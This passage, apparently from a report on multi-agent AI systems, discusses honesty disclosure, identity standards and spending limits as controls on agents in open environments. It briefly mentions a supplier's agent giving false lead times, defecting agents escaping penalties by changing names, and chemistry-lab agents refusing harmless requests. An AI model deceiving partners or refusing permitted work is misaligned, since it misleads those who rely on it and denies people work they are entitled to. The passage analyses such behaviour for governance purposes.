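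The value of disclosure also depends on how many honest agents can use it. Suppose 10% of agents are defectors and defectors never disclose. If 90% of honest agents can prove their honesty and do so, an agent that offers no proof has a 53% chance of being a defector. If only 20% can, the chance is 12%, and refusing to deal with everyone who lacks proof would exclude mostly honest agents.

### Who could enforce these remedies?

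*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes three settings. In the first, one organisation governs every agent. In the second, several organisations agree on common rules. In the third, open environments, agents meet on public infrastructure that no central authority governs. The further an organisation moves from the first setting, the more its safety depends on controls it cannot apply alone.

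A company that runs all its own agents can stop them from changing names, so it doesn't need an outside intermediary. A shared marketplace could require deposits and enforce contracts between its members. In an open environment, somebody would first have to issue identities that other platforms recognise. Reid and colleagues list standards for agent identity among the missing infrastructure.

Even good standards would be only a partial solution. Chard and colleagues point out that existing cryptographic certificates establish who operates a service, but not how well it performs. The supplier in the first section could easily pass such a check, because its agent really does work for that supplier. If the other firms later discovered the false lead times, verified identity would help them keep the supplier from escaping a fine or exclusion under a new name. None of the six behaviours in the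 Cairn simulations involved changing names, so the simulations don't show how much verified identity would improve a rating system.

An organisation in an open environment can still restrict its own agents, for example by limiting how much they spend with an unfamiliar partner. Such limits don't depend on an agent's judgement of who is dangerous, unlike the safety instructions that made the chemistry-lab agents refuse harmless requests. But they also limit what an honest stranger can contribute. If a firm limits each new partner to orders worth 1,000, a defector can take at most 1,000 from the firm before it has any evidence, but an honest supplier can't accept an order for 5,000.
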